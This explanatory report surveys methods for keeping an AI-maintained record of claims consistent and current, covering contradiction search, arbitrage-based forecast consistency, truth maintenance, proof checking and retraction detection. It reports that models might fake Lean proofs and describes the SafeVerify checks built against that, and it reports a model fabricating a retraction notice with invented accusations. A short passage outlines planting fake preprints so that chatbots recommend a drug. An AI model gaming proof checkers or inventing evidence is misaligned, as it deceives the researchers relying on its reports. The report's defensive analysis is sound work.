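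The rise to 0.94 is less impressive than it looks because the system enforces the property that the score measures. A model could also get a perfect score by answering "unknown" to everything, since it would then make no claims that could conflict. Salla and colleagues report that this did not happen, with "unknown" staying between 16% and 19% of answers for the two models they list. But they also write that, in cases with incomplete information, the method helped mainly by changing overconfident answers to "unknown". Both statements can be true if a similar number of "unknown" answers became definite, but the totals do not show whether they did.

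The paper also contradicts itself about its answer key. It states that solvers verified all the labels, but its description of quality control says that solvers checked only 50 of the 390 case files. The labels for the other 340 rely on agreement among three human annotators. The solvers agreed with the annotators in all 50 cases, so the labels may well be good, but most of the accuracy figures depend on human judgment.

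The translation into formulas is a further weak point. Two people checked 100 translations and found eight faulty ones, mostly with stray or missing parts. Salla and colleagues report that all eight led to a cautious "unknown". Scientific claims would be harder to translate than these constructed cases. If statement 3 about the drug read "Drugs that block protein K usually raise blood pressure", all four statements could be true together. A translation that left out "usually" would create a contradiction that is not in the sources.

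### Contradictions in large texts

In a large body of text, nobody knows in advance which claims to compare. One collection of workplace policies in *CLASH* (As Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has 1,755 clauses, which form about 1.5 million pairs. *CLASH* counts two clauses as contradictory if some situation falls under both and no course of action satisfies both. A strict leave policy for temporary staff and a generous one for professors do not conflict, because they never apply to the same person.

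CLASH first narrows down which pairs of clauses to check for contradictions. A language model adds a sentence to each clause explaining what the clause covers, and a search program finds clauses with similar meanings. The model also writes an imaginary clause that would contradict each real one, and the program ranks clauses that resemble it higher, so that the search finds opposites as well as paraphrases. This leaves about 31,000 pairs in the collection. A small model discards those with no plausible conflict, and another check examines each remaining pair with the five clauses before and after it, because the next clause often contains an exception.

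CLASH had F1 scores between 0.84 and 0.92 on three collections, while the simpler methods scored at most 0.34. But in the two policy collections, the researchers had written the contradictions themselves, for example by changing a deadline or reversing a rule. When they applied the system to the original documents of a university and a US federal agency, it helped them find five real contradictions.

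Searches for naturally occurring contradictions produce more false alarms. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) had language models look for contradictions within ten privacy policies. The models reported 120, of which 18 were real. With the best combination of model and instructions, about one report in four was correct. Two older rule-based tools found no real contradictions.

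Wikipedia is the largest text that researchers have searched this way. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, an agent that takes one fact, searches the encyclopedia for conflicting passages and explains unfamiliar names and terms to a human reviewer. CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed that 23 of these contradicted something else in Wikipedia.

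That is 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.6% to 5.0%. For the whole English Wikipedia, the interval corresponds to between 38 million and 122 million facts. The true rate may be higher, because CLAIRE can miss contradictions.

Many of the conflicts are small. In a separate set of 331 contradictory facts, more than half involved numbers, and 23% of the 331 were numbers, often years, that differed by one. A larger discrepancy involves a French duke who was born in 1492 and received his title in 1515. Another Wikipedia page lists the title as created in 1492.

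Such conflicts also affect fact-checking systems that use Wikipedia as a reference. A system that stops at the first supporting passage will miss any page that contradicts the claim. Semnani and colleagues found that other Wikipedia evidence contradicts 7.3% of the claims marked "supported" in FEVEROUS, a standard test for these systems.

CLAIRE was less reliable without a human reviewer. Given one contradictory and one consistent fact from the test set, it scored the contradictory one higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It confused people who share a name, treated rounded numbers as errors and compared facts from different years. It could also treat "Alice believes Earth is flat" and "Bob believes Earth is round" as a contradiction, although both reports can be true. Storing who said what, as the Scientist AI would, should prevent that last mistake.

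These results come from older models, including GPT-4o, so current ones may do better. Even so, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 65% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE's help than with search engines, chatbots and other tools of their choice.

### Betting against inconsistent probabilities

A solver of this kind cannot check a record that gives each claim a probability instead of calling it true or false. A system that gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to its denial has asserted neither, but its probabilities are inconsistent because they should add up to 1. Philosophers and statisticians have long described such errors in terms of betting. If someone treats inconsistent probabilities as fair prices for bets, an opponent can profit whatever happens by making a set of bets called a Dutch book.

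Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned the idea into a measure of how inconsistent a set of probabilities is. They call it the arbitrage metric, after traders who profit from mismatched prices. If prices never changed, the opponent could repeat the bets and win without limit, so the researchers imagine a market in which trades move the price. A trader who moves the price of a claim from a to p earns log p − log a dollars if the claim is true and log(1 − p) − log(1 − a) dollars if it is false, using natural logarithms.

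Suppose the forecaster gives a to a claim and b to its denial. The trader moves the prices to p and 1 − p, which add up to 1. If the claim is true, the denial is false, and the trader's total profit is

2 log p − log[a(1 − b)]

If the claim is false, it is

2 log(1 − p) − log[(1 − a)b]

Raising p increases the profit in the true case and reduces it in the false case. The guaranteed profit is therefore highest where the two are equal, which happens when

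p/(1 − p) = √[a(1 − b)] / √[(1 − a)b]

Putting this p back into either expression gives

guaranteed profit = −2 log(√[a(1 − b)] + √[(1 − a)b])

If a and b add up to 1, the sum in parentheses is 1 and the profit is zero. For 0.7 and 0.5, the square roots are 0.592 and 0.387, which add up to 0.979, so the profit is about 0.043. The trader makes this profit by moving the probability of the claim to about 0.604 and that of its denial to 0.396. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure, so this pair clearly fails. Probabilities of 0.5 for a claim and 0.6 for its denial would allow a profit of roughly 0.01.

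The measure depends on the probabilities themselves as well as on how far their sum is from 1. The pairs 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.89 and 0.01, both have sums that are off by 0.1. But the second pair allows a profit of about 0.057, more than five times that of the first, because moving from 0.01 to 0.1 changes the odds much more than moving from 0.5 to 0.6. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) instead records only whether a Dutch book exists, since a bettor could multiply any profit by raising the stakes. For a record of claims, a graded measure is more useful, because few language models give exactly consistent probabilities and their answers vary from run to run.

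### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues applied ten checks of this kind to forecasts by models from 2024. One check concerns conditional probabilities. If a forecaster gives 0.5 to a bill passing and 0.4 to a court striking it down if it passes, it should give 0.2 to both happening. Once the outcomes were known, the researchers compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, the mean squared error of its probabilities.

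Across all ten checks, inconsistency correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions written from news articles, so more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. But the relationship varied widely between checks. For the conditional check, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.71 respectively. For the check on a claim and its denial, the correlation was 0.60 on the website questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters that were more consistent on this check tended to be slightly less accurate.

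Some of the correlation arises because more capable models do better at most tasks. Scores on a general knowledge exam also correlated with forecasting accuracy, at 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency was a somewhat better predictor overall, but there were few forecasters, and the researchers excluded any that did worse than always answering 0.5.

Later work found a stronger relationship. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's return the next day would fall in various ranges. In one case the answers were 0.4000 for one range, 0.3833 for the range next to it and 0.8167 for the two combined, although the first two add up to only 0.7833. The researchers used all the ranges at once to calculate the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. The models' rankings by this profit and by Brier score had a correlation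 of 0.91.

Even so, the models differed far more in consistency than in accuracy. The guaranteed profit varied by a factor of about 100 between models, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The ranking came from one kind of question about stocks, so it may not apply to medicine or mathematics.

Andrews and Sarkar also found that wording alone could change a model's consistency. They tested GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent of the 15 models. Adding an irrelevant remark to each question, such as a mention that the user had drunk coffee that morning, usually made its answers less consistent. A remark that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%" had one of the largest effects. When the researchers asked about all 14 ranges in one prompt, the inconsistency almost disappeared. The model had no more evidence about the stock, so this consistency is a poor reason to trust the forecast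 more.

A direct test of whether consistency improves forecasts is to correct inconsistent probabilities and see whether they become more accurate. Paleka and colleagues corrected a model's forecasts using the trader's final prices in the arbitrage calculation, which are consistent. The corrected forecasts did better on the consistency check used to correct them, but they were not reliably better on other checks or more accurate.

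Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success with a different kind of repair. For each question, a language model generated related ones, such as its opposite and versions with stricter or looser conditions. A forecaster based on GPT-5.1 answered each question separately, using web searches. The researchers then trained a smaller model to read all the probabilities and the reasoning behind them, and to produce a corrected set. The table compares this with other repairs. The right-hand column shows how much each repair reduced violations of the rule that the probabilities of a complete set of alternatives must add up to 1.

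| Repair | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Moving to nearby consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained language model told to reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |

The two repairs that made the probabilities perfectly consistent helped accuracy the least, and one of them reduced it. When Yuan and colleagues removed the reasoning from their method, its improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from using inconsistencies to find conflicting forecasts and comparing the evidence behind them, rather than from adjusting the probabilities until they added up.

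### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

Mathematical conjectures expose a problem with the usual standard of consistency. A perfectly consistent forecaster, like the Scientist AI's ideal posterior, assigns probability 1 to every provable statement. If the Riemann hypothesis is provable, anyone who assigns it 0.9 is inconsistent, and a bettor could in principle buy the claim at that price and be certain to profit. But nobody could know that the bet was safe without a proof.

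*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) proposed a standard that takes this into account. It describes a market that sets prices between 0 and 1 for mathematical statements and revises them every day, while a theorem prover keeps publishing new results. A companion paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), explains that the market meets the standard if no trader that a computer can run efficiently can exploit it. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit over time while its possible losses stay limited. The market can price a provable conjecture at 0.9 because the standard considers only efficient traders, and finding the safe bet might take them far too much computation.

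Suppose a program can easily generate a series of provable statements, but the theorem prover takes longer to prove each one than the last. If the market always priced these statements at 0.6, a trader could buy one, wait for its proof, collect a profit of 0.4 and then buy another. It would never risk more than 0.6 at a time, and its total profit would grow without limit. A market that no efficient trader can exploit must therefore price later statements close to 1, even before their proofs appear.

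Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this standard, and that its prices obey the laws of probability in the long run. Statements that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove end up with prices strictly between 0 and 1. In theory, then, a system can assign reasonable probabilities to unproved statements and systematically improve them as proofs arrive.

The algorithm is far too slow to use. It simulates a growing list of possible traders and searches by brute force for prices at which their combined strategies cannot make money. With just 50 statements and prices in steps of 0.01, there are about 10^100 combinations of prices.

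Its guarantees also include no date by which the prices must become reliable. A market that meets the standard still meets it if someone changes its prices on any finite number of days, so its first million days of prices could be nonsense. The result provides no number for how much to trust a particular conjecture today, and it does not show that a language model's probability of 0.9 is a good estimate.

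### From consistency to truth

A contradiction proves that at least one claim is false, provided that the translation is right and the claims concern the same things at the same time. Claims that don't contradict each other can still all be false. For example, a record might contain the claims that the leukemia drug blocks protein K, that every drug that blocks protein K raises blood pressure, and that the leukemia drug raises blood pressure. These claims are consistent, but all three would be false if the leukemia drug did neither and some other drugs that block protein K left blood pressure unchanged.

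Serious scientific expectations can be consistent with one another and still be false, as happened with ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication. Before the autumn of 2026, the claim that ω is 2 did not conflict with anything mathematicians had proved. Other claims followed from it, such as that ω is below 2.1. These claims were consistent with one another, but all of them were false. They had contradicted the axioms all along, but a solver can find only the contradictions that follow from the formulas it receives, within the time it has, and deriving this contradiction was itself the open problem.

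Passing a consistency test can still be evidence for a claim, and that evidence is stronger when a false claim would fail more often. Suppose a claim starts at 50% and would certainly pass if it were true. Passing raises the probability to only 56% if a false claim would pass 80% of the time, but to 83% if a false claim would pass 20% of the time. A claim with many precise links to independently established facts therefore gains more from passing than an isolated one. Links to claims that the same model generated from the same mistaken assumption add very little, because such claims usually agree even when they are false.

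*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) shows that neither consistency nor calibration in a system's stated confidences implies the other. If half the claims in a set are true, a system could give 1 to the true claims, 0 to the false ones and 0.5 to every denial. Its confidences would be calibrated for both claims and denials, since half the denials are true, but each claim and its denial would add up to 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1. A system that gave 0.9 to every claim and 0.1 to every denial would be consistent, since each pair adds up to 1, but not calibrated, since only half the claims are true.

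Inconsistency can nevertheless prove that a system is miscalibrated if it persists on average. Suppose a system's average confidence is 0.60 for a set of claims and 0.55 for their denials. The share of true claims and the share of true denials must add up to 1, but the averages add up to 1.15. The two averages must therefore be wrong by at least 0.15 in total, whichever claims are true. The calculation cannot show how much of the error is in each average. Kato generalized this reasoning and applied it to four prediction systems on two datasets. All seven final tests proved some miscalibration without using any correct answers. A result of zero would have meant only that the test had found no proof of miscalibration.

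A system that records claims should therefore treat a contradiction as a reason to look for more evidence. For the leukemia drug, it could mark statements 1, 3 and 4 as contested, link them to one another and leave statement 2 unchanged. A researcher could then measure patients' blood pressure again, test whether the drug blocks protein K, or look for a drug that blocks the protein without raising blood pressure. If the system automatically withdrew one of the three contested statements without telling the researcher, the contradiction would disappear from the record, but the researcher would no longer know that there was anything to test.

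## What happens when a claim's support changes

If a new trial shows that the leukemia drug does raise blood pressure, a researcher can mark statement 4 as refuted. But other claims may have relied on statement 4, such as advice that patients with high blood pressure can safely take the drug. A system can find those claims only if it has stored which claims depend on which. It also needs a date for each status, because a label that was correct can become wrong as evidence changes.

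A record of a claim's status often needs two dates, one for when the evidence appeared and one for when someone last looked for it. For example, the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems on the list went from "open" to "solved" in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

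Few lists fully track changes in a claim's support. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a ranking compiled with language models, has finer labels than "open" and "solved". In its October 6 edition, 238 problems are simply open, 243 are open with special cases solved, 11 are open with a disputed claim of a solution, and 6 have a claimed solution under review. But only 148 of the 500 entries have separately dated status notes, and ProofAtlas warns that a date does not mean anyone has checked the literature since.

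### Storing the reasons for each claim

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, which works alongside a separate program that draws conclusions. The system stores the justifications for each conclusion, meaning the claims it was derived from, and works out which conclusions still have support. Despite its name, it does not test whether anything is true. A claim is "in" if at least one of its justifications holds and "out" if none does. Premises are in until someone withdraws them.

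Suppose paper A measured how the leukemia drug binds to protein K, and paper B counted dead leukemia cells after adding the drug. The record contains five claims. For brevity, it assumes the general biology, including that leukemia cells die when something blocks protein K.

| | Claim | Justifications | After a journal retracts paper A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paper A's measurements are sound | Premise | Out |
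| 2 | Paper B's measurements are sound | Premise | In |
| 3 | The drug blocks protein K | Claim 1 | Out |
| 4 | The drug kills leukemia cells in a dish | Claim 3, or claim 2 | In |
| 5 | The drug works best in patients with a lot of protein K | Claim 3 | Out |

When the journal retracts paper A, someone withdraws claim 1. The program looks up the claims that list claim 1 as a justification and finds claim 3, which goes out because it has no other support. It then looks up the claims that list claim 3 and finds claims 4 and 5. Claim 5 goes out too, but claim 4 stays in because paper B still supports it. Nothing else depends on these claims, so the program stops.

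A claim marked "out" may still be true. In *An Assumption-based TMS*, de Kleer (1986) warns against confusing a lack of belief in a claim with a belief that it is false. The drug may well block protein K, but nobody now has good evidence that it does. Claim 3 should therefore be marked conjectural, not refuted.

A claim that stays in can still become less probable. Suppose papers A and B each multiplied the odds of claim 4 by 4 and together brought its probability to 80%. If paper A is retracted, the probability falls to 50%. Doyle's scheme doesn't represent probabilities, but a system could store the factor of 4 beside each justification and divide it out after a retraction, which it couldn't do if it had stored only the 80%.

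De Kleer, who worked at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, changed the program to label each claim with the sets of assumptions that are enough to derive it. Claim 3 gets the label {1}, and claim 4 gets {1} and {2}, since either paper is enough. A conclusion that needed both papers would get {1, 2}. To handle the retraction, the program ignores every set that contains 1, and any claim with no sets left is out. It does not have to trace the consequences step by step. If the journal reinstates paper A, claims 3 and 5 come back at once, with no need to derive them again.

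The labels also limit the damage from contradictions. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a single conflict could make a whole record worthless. Suppose paper C implies that the drug never enters cells, while paper A implies that it acts inside them. The program records the pair {A, C} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that cannot all hold, and discards only conclusions that need both papers. Conclusions from either paper alone remain available. A solver that repairs contradictions has to choose which claim to give up, but here a researcher can postpone that choice until there is more evidence.

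De Kleer had used the same idea to find faults in electronic circuits. Each assumption was that a particular component worked. When predictions based on these assumptions conflicted with a measurement, at least one of the components behind those predictions had to be faulty, and the program could suggest what to measure next.

This depends on someone recording the justifications correctly. If the record had left out paper B's support for claim 4, the program would have withdrawn a claim that still had good evidence. If the record had listed a justification that does not support claim 5, the program would have kept that claim. A language model could extract the justifications from papers, but its mistakes would then affect which claims the program withdraws.

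Such a program would now have plenty of work in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that by October 10 OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which they consider normal for new mathematics. One paper in the release settles whether an algorithm can determine if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof relies on two other results from the release, which nobody had confirmed at the time. If either result failed, this proof would fail too until someone found a way around the gap.

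Another paper in the release shows how a claim can gain a second justification. It proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. It proves the same for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came six weeks later. It places all the zeta function's nontrivial zeros at real part 1/2, which implies the earlier result for that function. If OpenAI withdrew the October paper, the claim about the zeta function would still follow from the November proof, but the claim about the Dirichlet L-functions would not, because the Riemann hypothesis does not cover them.

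### Changing a fact inside a language model

A language model has no list of justifications, so a program cannot look up which of its answers depend on paper A. Developers can retrain the model on newer text, but that text will still include many old articles that cite paper A. They can also edit selected weights so that the model answers one question differently.

An edit can change answers that it should have left alone. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) writes the model's knowledge after an edit as

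F′ = F + ΔF + R(ΔF)

Here F is the original set of facts, ΔF is the intended change and R(ΔF) is everything else that changes with it, known as ripple effects. Some ripples reach other facts about the same subject. For example, an edit to a person's birthplace can alter other things the model says about that person. Others reach facts with no obvious connection to the edited one, because the model encodes them in similar ways. The paper's method, CLaRE, estimates the risk of ripples between two facts by comparing the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model.

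Changes to a model therefore spread between facts with similar encodings, whereas in a truth maintenance system they spread from a claim to the others whose recorded reasons include it. If someone edited a model to stop it claiming that the drug blocks protein K, the model might still recommend the drug for patients with a lot of protein K, but now make a mistake about a different drug.

Researchers also test whether editing one fact in a model changes the facts that depend on it. RippleEdits, a test Cohen and colleagues published in 2024, makes an edit and then checks facts that follow from it logically, facts that combine it with other information in the model, and facts that should have stayed the same. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied 100 of these edits to LLaDA and Dream, two models that write by filling in blanks instead of adding one word after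 another. Among successful edits, the score for logical consequences was only 33% for LLaDA and 50% for Dream.

Those figures come from nine edits for LLaDA and eight for Dream, because few edits had suitable questions. With eight yes-or-no results, a score of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 84%. The results show that a successful edit can leave its consequences unchanged, but not how often this happens. They also concern people, places and other well-known subjects, not scientific evidence.

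### How quickly "open" goes out of date

A model's memory can also be wrong because the world has changed since its training. Medical claims usually gain or lose support over years, as trials accumulate, but a mathematical conjecture can become a theorem overnight. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most in a single year was four.

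A model whose training text ended in early June 2026 would still describe all 32 as open. Before this year, mathematicians resolved fewer than one of these problems a year on average, so a model a year out of date would typically have been wrong about at most one. If the recent pace continued, the share still open after m months would be 0.68^(m/6), or 46% after one year and 21% after two. Models are improving but the remaining problems may be harder, so the pace may well change. Still, a system could use a curve like this to decide when an "open" label is too old to repeat without a new search.

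AI systems are also resolving obscure conjectures. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) tested language models on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a database of number sequences such as the primes. Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already translated the conjectures into Lean. Each model had a budget of up to $50 per conjecture to prove or disprove it. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147, or 30%, at an average cost of about $10 per solution. GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%.

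Adamczewski also tried a $200 budget on a random sample of 100 of the conjectures. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of them, which suggests it would resolve about 216 of the full set with that budget. Each tenfold increase in spending raised the share resolved by roughly ten percentage points, with no clear sign of leveling off. Giving the models 476,000 mathematics papers to consult made no difference.

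Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia lists no references or links for the underlying sequence, and a single mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37%. The label "open" covers both these conjectures and problems that experts have worked on for a century, so it is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. A list of past attempts would be more informative, but people announce successes and rarely failures, as Epoch AI, the research group where Adamczewski works, points out. OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, according to Leech and colleagues. Mathematicians could use a record of what the model tried on the other 3,600 or so to see which conjectures it had seriously tried and failed to resolve.

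AI systems also make mistakes when they sort open conjectures from settled ones. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) collected conjectures from papers posted since February 2026 and used a small model, GPT-5 Mini, to pick out the open ones. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, then reviewed 2,261 of these and rejected 337, or 15%. Some errors survived both checks. The researchers gave 200 of the remaining conjectures to OpenAI's models to solve, and nine of the resulting proofs concerned conjectures that someone had already settled in a later preprint.

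### What a Lean proof settles

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, unless Lean's core checking program, the kernel, has a bug. That is stronger support than agreement among any number of experts or models. But an AI system that gets credit for accepted proofs might find ways to fake them, so Adamczewski designed the test assuming that the models might cheat.

Each model worked in a sealed-off software environment without internet access, where tampering with Lean would achieve nothing, because only the text of its proof left that environment. A clean copy of Lean compiled the text in a second environment, and a program called SafeVerify checked the result in a third. SafeVerify tests for several kinds of fabricated proof:

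- The proof must be of the original statement, not a similar one.
- The definitions behind the statement must be unchanged.
- The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms, so a model cannot simply assume the answer.
- Every step must pass through a fresh copy of the kernel, in case the model found a way to skip it the first time.

Anyone who relies on the result still has to trust the kernel, SafeVerify and the separation between the environments. To test SafeVerify, Adamczewski ran Claude Opus 4.8's submissions through a second checker, Comparator. Comparator rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean versions had an unusual defect, and it accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources. The total fell from 147 to 144 without any new mathematics. A record of theorems should therefore include which checker accepted each proof.

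Neither checker can test whether the Lean statement matches what the mathematician meant. Adamczewski expects that some of the 492 conjectures are mistranslated, although statements about whole numbers are easier to translate than most. Mistranslated conjectures are probably easier to resolve, so they would be more common among the solved ones. If 10 of the 492 were mistranslated and Claude had resolved eight of those, mistranslations would make up 2% of the conjectures but 5% of Claude's 147 solutions. People reviewed all 44 solutions that Google DeepMind's system had produced earlier, looked for mistranslations and found none. That is reassuring, but 44 solutions could easily include no mistranslations even if the rate were 5%.

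The same question applies to OpenAI's October release. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. An expert can compare the Lean statement about zeros above 7/8 with the original problem in minutes, because it is only nine lines long and uses the shared library's definition of the zeta function. A statement that relies on many new definitions would take far longer.

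Even a perfect translation of a conjecture can differ from what the mathematician meant if the mathematician left out a condition. OpenAI's models proposed counterexamples to 70 of Jenne and colleagues' 200 conjectures and proofs of 55. One counterexample was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a graph with one vertex. The mathematicians who posed those conjectures almost certainly meant to exclude such cases. The researchers asked a model whether faulty wording explained the counterexamples from the first two rounds, and it rated this as plausible for many of them. Only new copies of the models that wrote the proposed solutions have reviewed them, and no experts have, so the totals are not counts of solved problems.

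A system can handle these cases by storing two claims. The conjecture as printed is refuted, and the conjecture with the missing condition added is still open. If the system stored only the first, readers might think an important idea had failed when its author had just left out a condition such as "with at least two elements".

### Retracted papers

A truth maintenance system withdraws a claim only after someone reports that a premise has failed. In science, the journal often provides that report as a retraction notice, but people and programs keep using the retracted paper. They may have an old copy or have read a Wikipedia article that relies on the paper.

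In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested whether language models can identify retracted articles without looking them up. He chose 161 retracted articles that had drawn a lot of attention online, because the models' training data was most likely to cover those. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. He gave three models each article's title and abstract and asked whether a journal had retracted it. The models answered no at least 82% of the time.

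Combining the models' answers does not help much. The last two rows of this table follow from Thelwall's counts of how often the models agreed.

| Who flags the article as retracted | Articles caught, out of 161 |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) |
| At least two of the three | 23 (14%) |
| At least one of the three | 36 (22%) |

A majority vote of the three models catches fewer retractions than the best single model. All three missed the same 125 articles, compared with about 98 expected if their errors were independent. They probably share more errors because they learned from much of the same text.

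The models seldom made the opposite mistake. Given the titles and abstracts of about 34,000 other articles, they wrongly reported a retraction 28 times in roughly 48,800 usable answers. But retractions are so rare that even this low error rate could make most flags wrong. If 200 of every 100,000 papers were retracted, a model with these rates would flag about 30 of them, miss the other 170, and wrongly flag about 57 sound papers. Only about a third of its flags would be right.

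The models also invented evidence for their answers. When asked to copy out the retraction notice, one model produced a full notice for an article that no journal had retracted. The notice included accusations of plagiarism and mathematical errors, citations of three papers that had supposedly been copied, an editor-in-chief's signature and a document identifier ending in "xxxx". Thelwall's instructions may have encouraged this by including a request for the text of a notice, although only "if relevant".

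Even when a model correctly identified a paper as retracted, it usually gave the wrong reason. For a paper on superconductivity near room temperature, Gemma 3 mentioned fabricated data, but according to the journal's notice, the paper misdescribed the materials, the measurements and the processing of the data. The reason matters to anyone updating a record, because a finding loses its support if the measurements are unreliable but keeps its support from an earlier publication if the journal retracted the paper as a duplicate.

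These models also could not identify which papers deserve retraction by reading them. When Thelwall asked whether the full articles contained "clear errors" in their methods, Gemma 3 flagged at least 97% of the articles in every journal where he tested it. He checked some of the reported errors in 30 articles and found that some were wrong and others trivial. Only two seemed like plausible serious problems, and both were too complex for him to judge.

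Three articles in the comparison set happened to have the word "RETRACTED" at the start of their titles. When the models received the full text of these articles, they correctly reported the retraction in eight of nine cases. Nine cases are very few, but the models evidently can use a retraction label when they are given one. A system should therefore look up each source in a database of retractions and put the result next to the text, as the manuscript checker sciwrite-lint already does for references. Thelwall studied models running offline. Chatbots that search the web could do the same lookup, though they won't necessarily do so.

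### Invented, circular and planted support

A lookup also catches references to papers that do not exist. The invented retraction notice would fail because no document has an identifier ending in "xxxx". A more convincing fake might use the identifier of a real but unrelated paper, so the program must also compare the title and authors.

Circular citation is harder to spot because every source in the circle is real. Suppose two review articles state that the drug blocks protein K. The first cites paper A and the second review, and the second cites only the first. If paper A is retracted, the reviews support only each other, but a program that keeps any claim with at least one remaining justification would still keep the claim from both reviews.

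De Kleer's labels avoid this mistake. Paper A is the only original evidence behind either review, so both have the label {1} and lose it when claim 1 goes out. A program without such labels can get the same result in two steps. It first marks as out everything that depended on paper A, directly or indirectly. It then restores only the claims it can reach from the remaining premises. Neither review is reachable, so both stay out.

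Someone who wants chatbots to recommend a drug could post a preprint with made-up results and create 20 websites that repeat them. Anyone could look up these sources. If the system traces the websites back to the preprint, it labels all 20 as depending on it and counts them as one source. Once someone shows that the results were made up, withdrawing the preprint as a premise also removes the support it gave to other claims.

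Until someone discovers the fabrication, made-up results look like any other premise. Tracing a claim to its origin doesn't show whether the people who first made it told the truth. A system can limit the harm by not labeling a claim established until at least two separate sets of assumptions support it. An attacker who knows the rule can post two preprints under different names, so the system would also have to check whether the laboratories exist, whether they share authors or data, and whether anyone unconnected to them has obtained the same result.

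## Estimating and training confidence in each claim

A claim supported by two unconnected laboratories might be 60% likely or 95% likely. A label such as "supported" doesn't distinguish between the two, so many designs also attach a confidence to each claim, usually produced by a language model. Developers have four common ways to get this number.

| Method | What it measures | When it misleads |
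|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How predictable the model found the wording | A wrong date or number sits in an otherwise ordinary sentence |
| Asking the model | What the model writes when someone asks how sure it is | Training has taught the model to sound sure |
| Agreement among samples | How often the model repeats the claim when it answers again | The model makes the same error every time |
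| Probes | How closely the model's internal state resembles its state on questions it got right | The subject differs from the probe's training examples |

### What the four numbers mean

A language model gives a probability to each token it writes. The simplest confidence score for a claim is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which keeps long claims from automatically scoring lower. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) uses this score for models whose token probabilities are available. Suppose a model writes "The trial began in 2019", with a probability of 0.9 for each of the first four words and 0.3 for the year. The claim scores (0.9⁴ × 0.3)^(1/5), or 0.72, even though the year is the part most likely to be wrong. If the model had written "The first trial of the new drug began in 2019",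 with 0.9 for each of the nine words before the year and still 0.3 for the year, the score would rise to 0.81.

These scores can be nearly useless for telling true claims from false ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) used the token probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to score the claims it made. The AUROC was 0.69 on biographies but only 0.54 on FactBench, a set of prompts that tend to make models err.

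Developers can also ask the model how sure it is, which works even when a company reveals only the model's text. But the model generates its reply like any other text, so the stated confidence depends on how people write about certainty and on what the model's training rewarded. Abbasli's team measured the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The gap was 0.04 for Mistral 7B but 0.31 for GPT-4o, a much more capable model.

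A third option is to ask the model the same question several times. If a claim appears in eight answers out of ten, its confidence score is 0.8. This catches details that the model makes up, such as a year that changes from answer to answer, but not errors that it has learned. Before the autumn of 2026, a model might have answered in all ten samples that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 2. Asking it a thousand times would have made the score more precise, but the claim no more likely to be true. Asking different models helps only if they make different errors, and the three models that Thelwall tested all missed the same 125 retracted articles.

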